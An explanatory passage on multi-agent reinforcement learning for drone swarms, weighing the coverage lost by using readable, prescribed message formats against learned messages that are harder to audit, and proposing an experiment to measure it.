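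Critics of a prescribed format usually argue that it makes the team perform worse. Experimenters have tested this only in small simulations, with mixed results. Teams with a fixed code played more slowly in Zhang's treasure game, but teams with hand-written vocabularies played better in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Nobody seems to have measured how much performance a real swarm loses when its messages follow a prescribed format instead of a learned one. Fan and colleagues didn't test a prescribed format either, but their results suggest an upper limit for their task. Their team covered 76% of users with learned messages and 65% with no messages. A team that gained nothing from prescribed messages could ignore them and, if training went equally well, still cover 65%. The loss would then be at most 11 percentage points, or about one user in ten.

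To measure how much coverage the swarm would actually lose by using readable messages, the designers could train a third team in which each drone sends its own position and velocity and the positions of the users it is covering. With ten users, this takes at most 24 numbers, compared with 64 for the learned message. If the third team covered close to 76 percent of users, the designers would have little reason to use a learned message that nobody can read. If it covered 66 percent, they would have to decide whether covering one more user in ten is worth making the swarm harder to audit.
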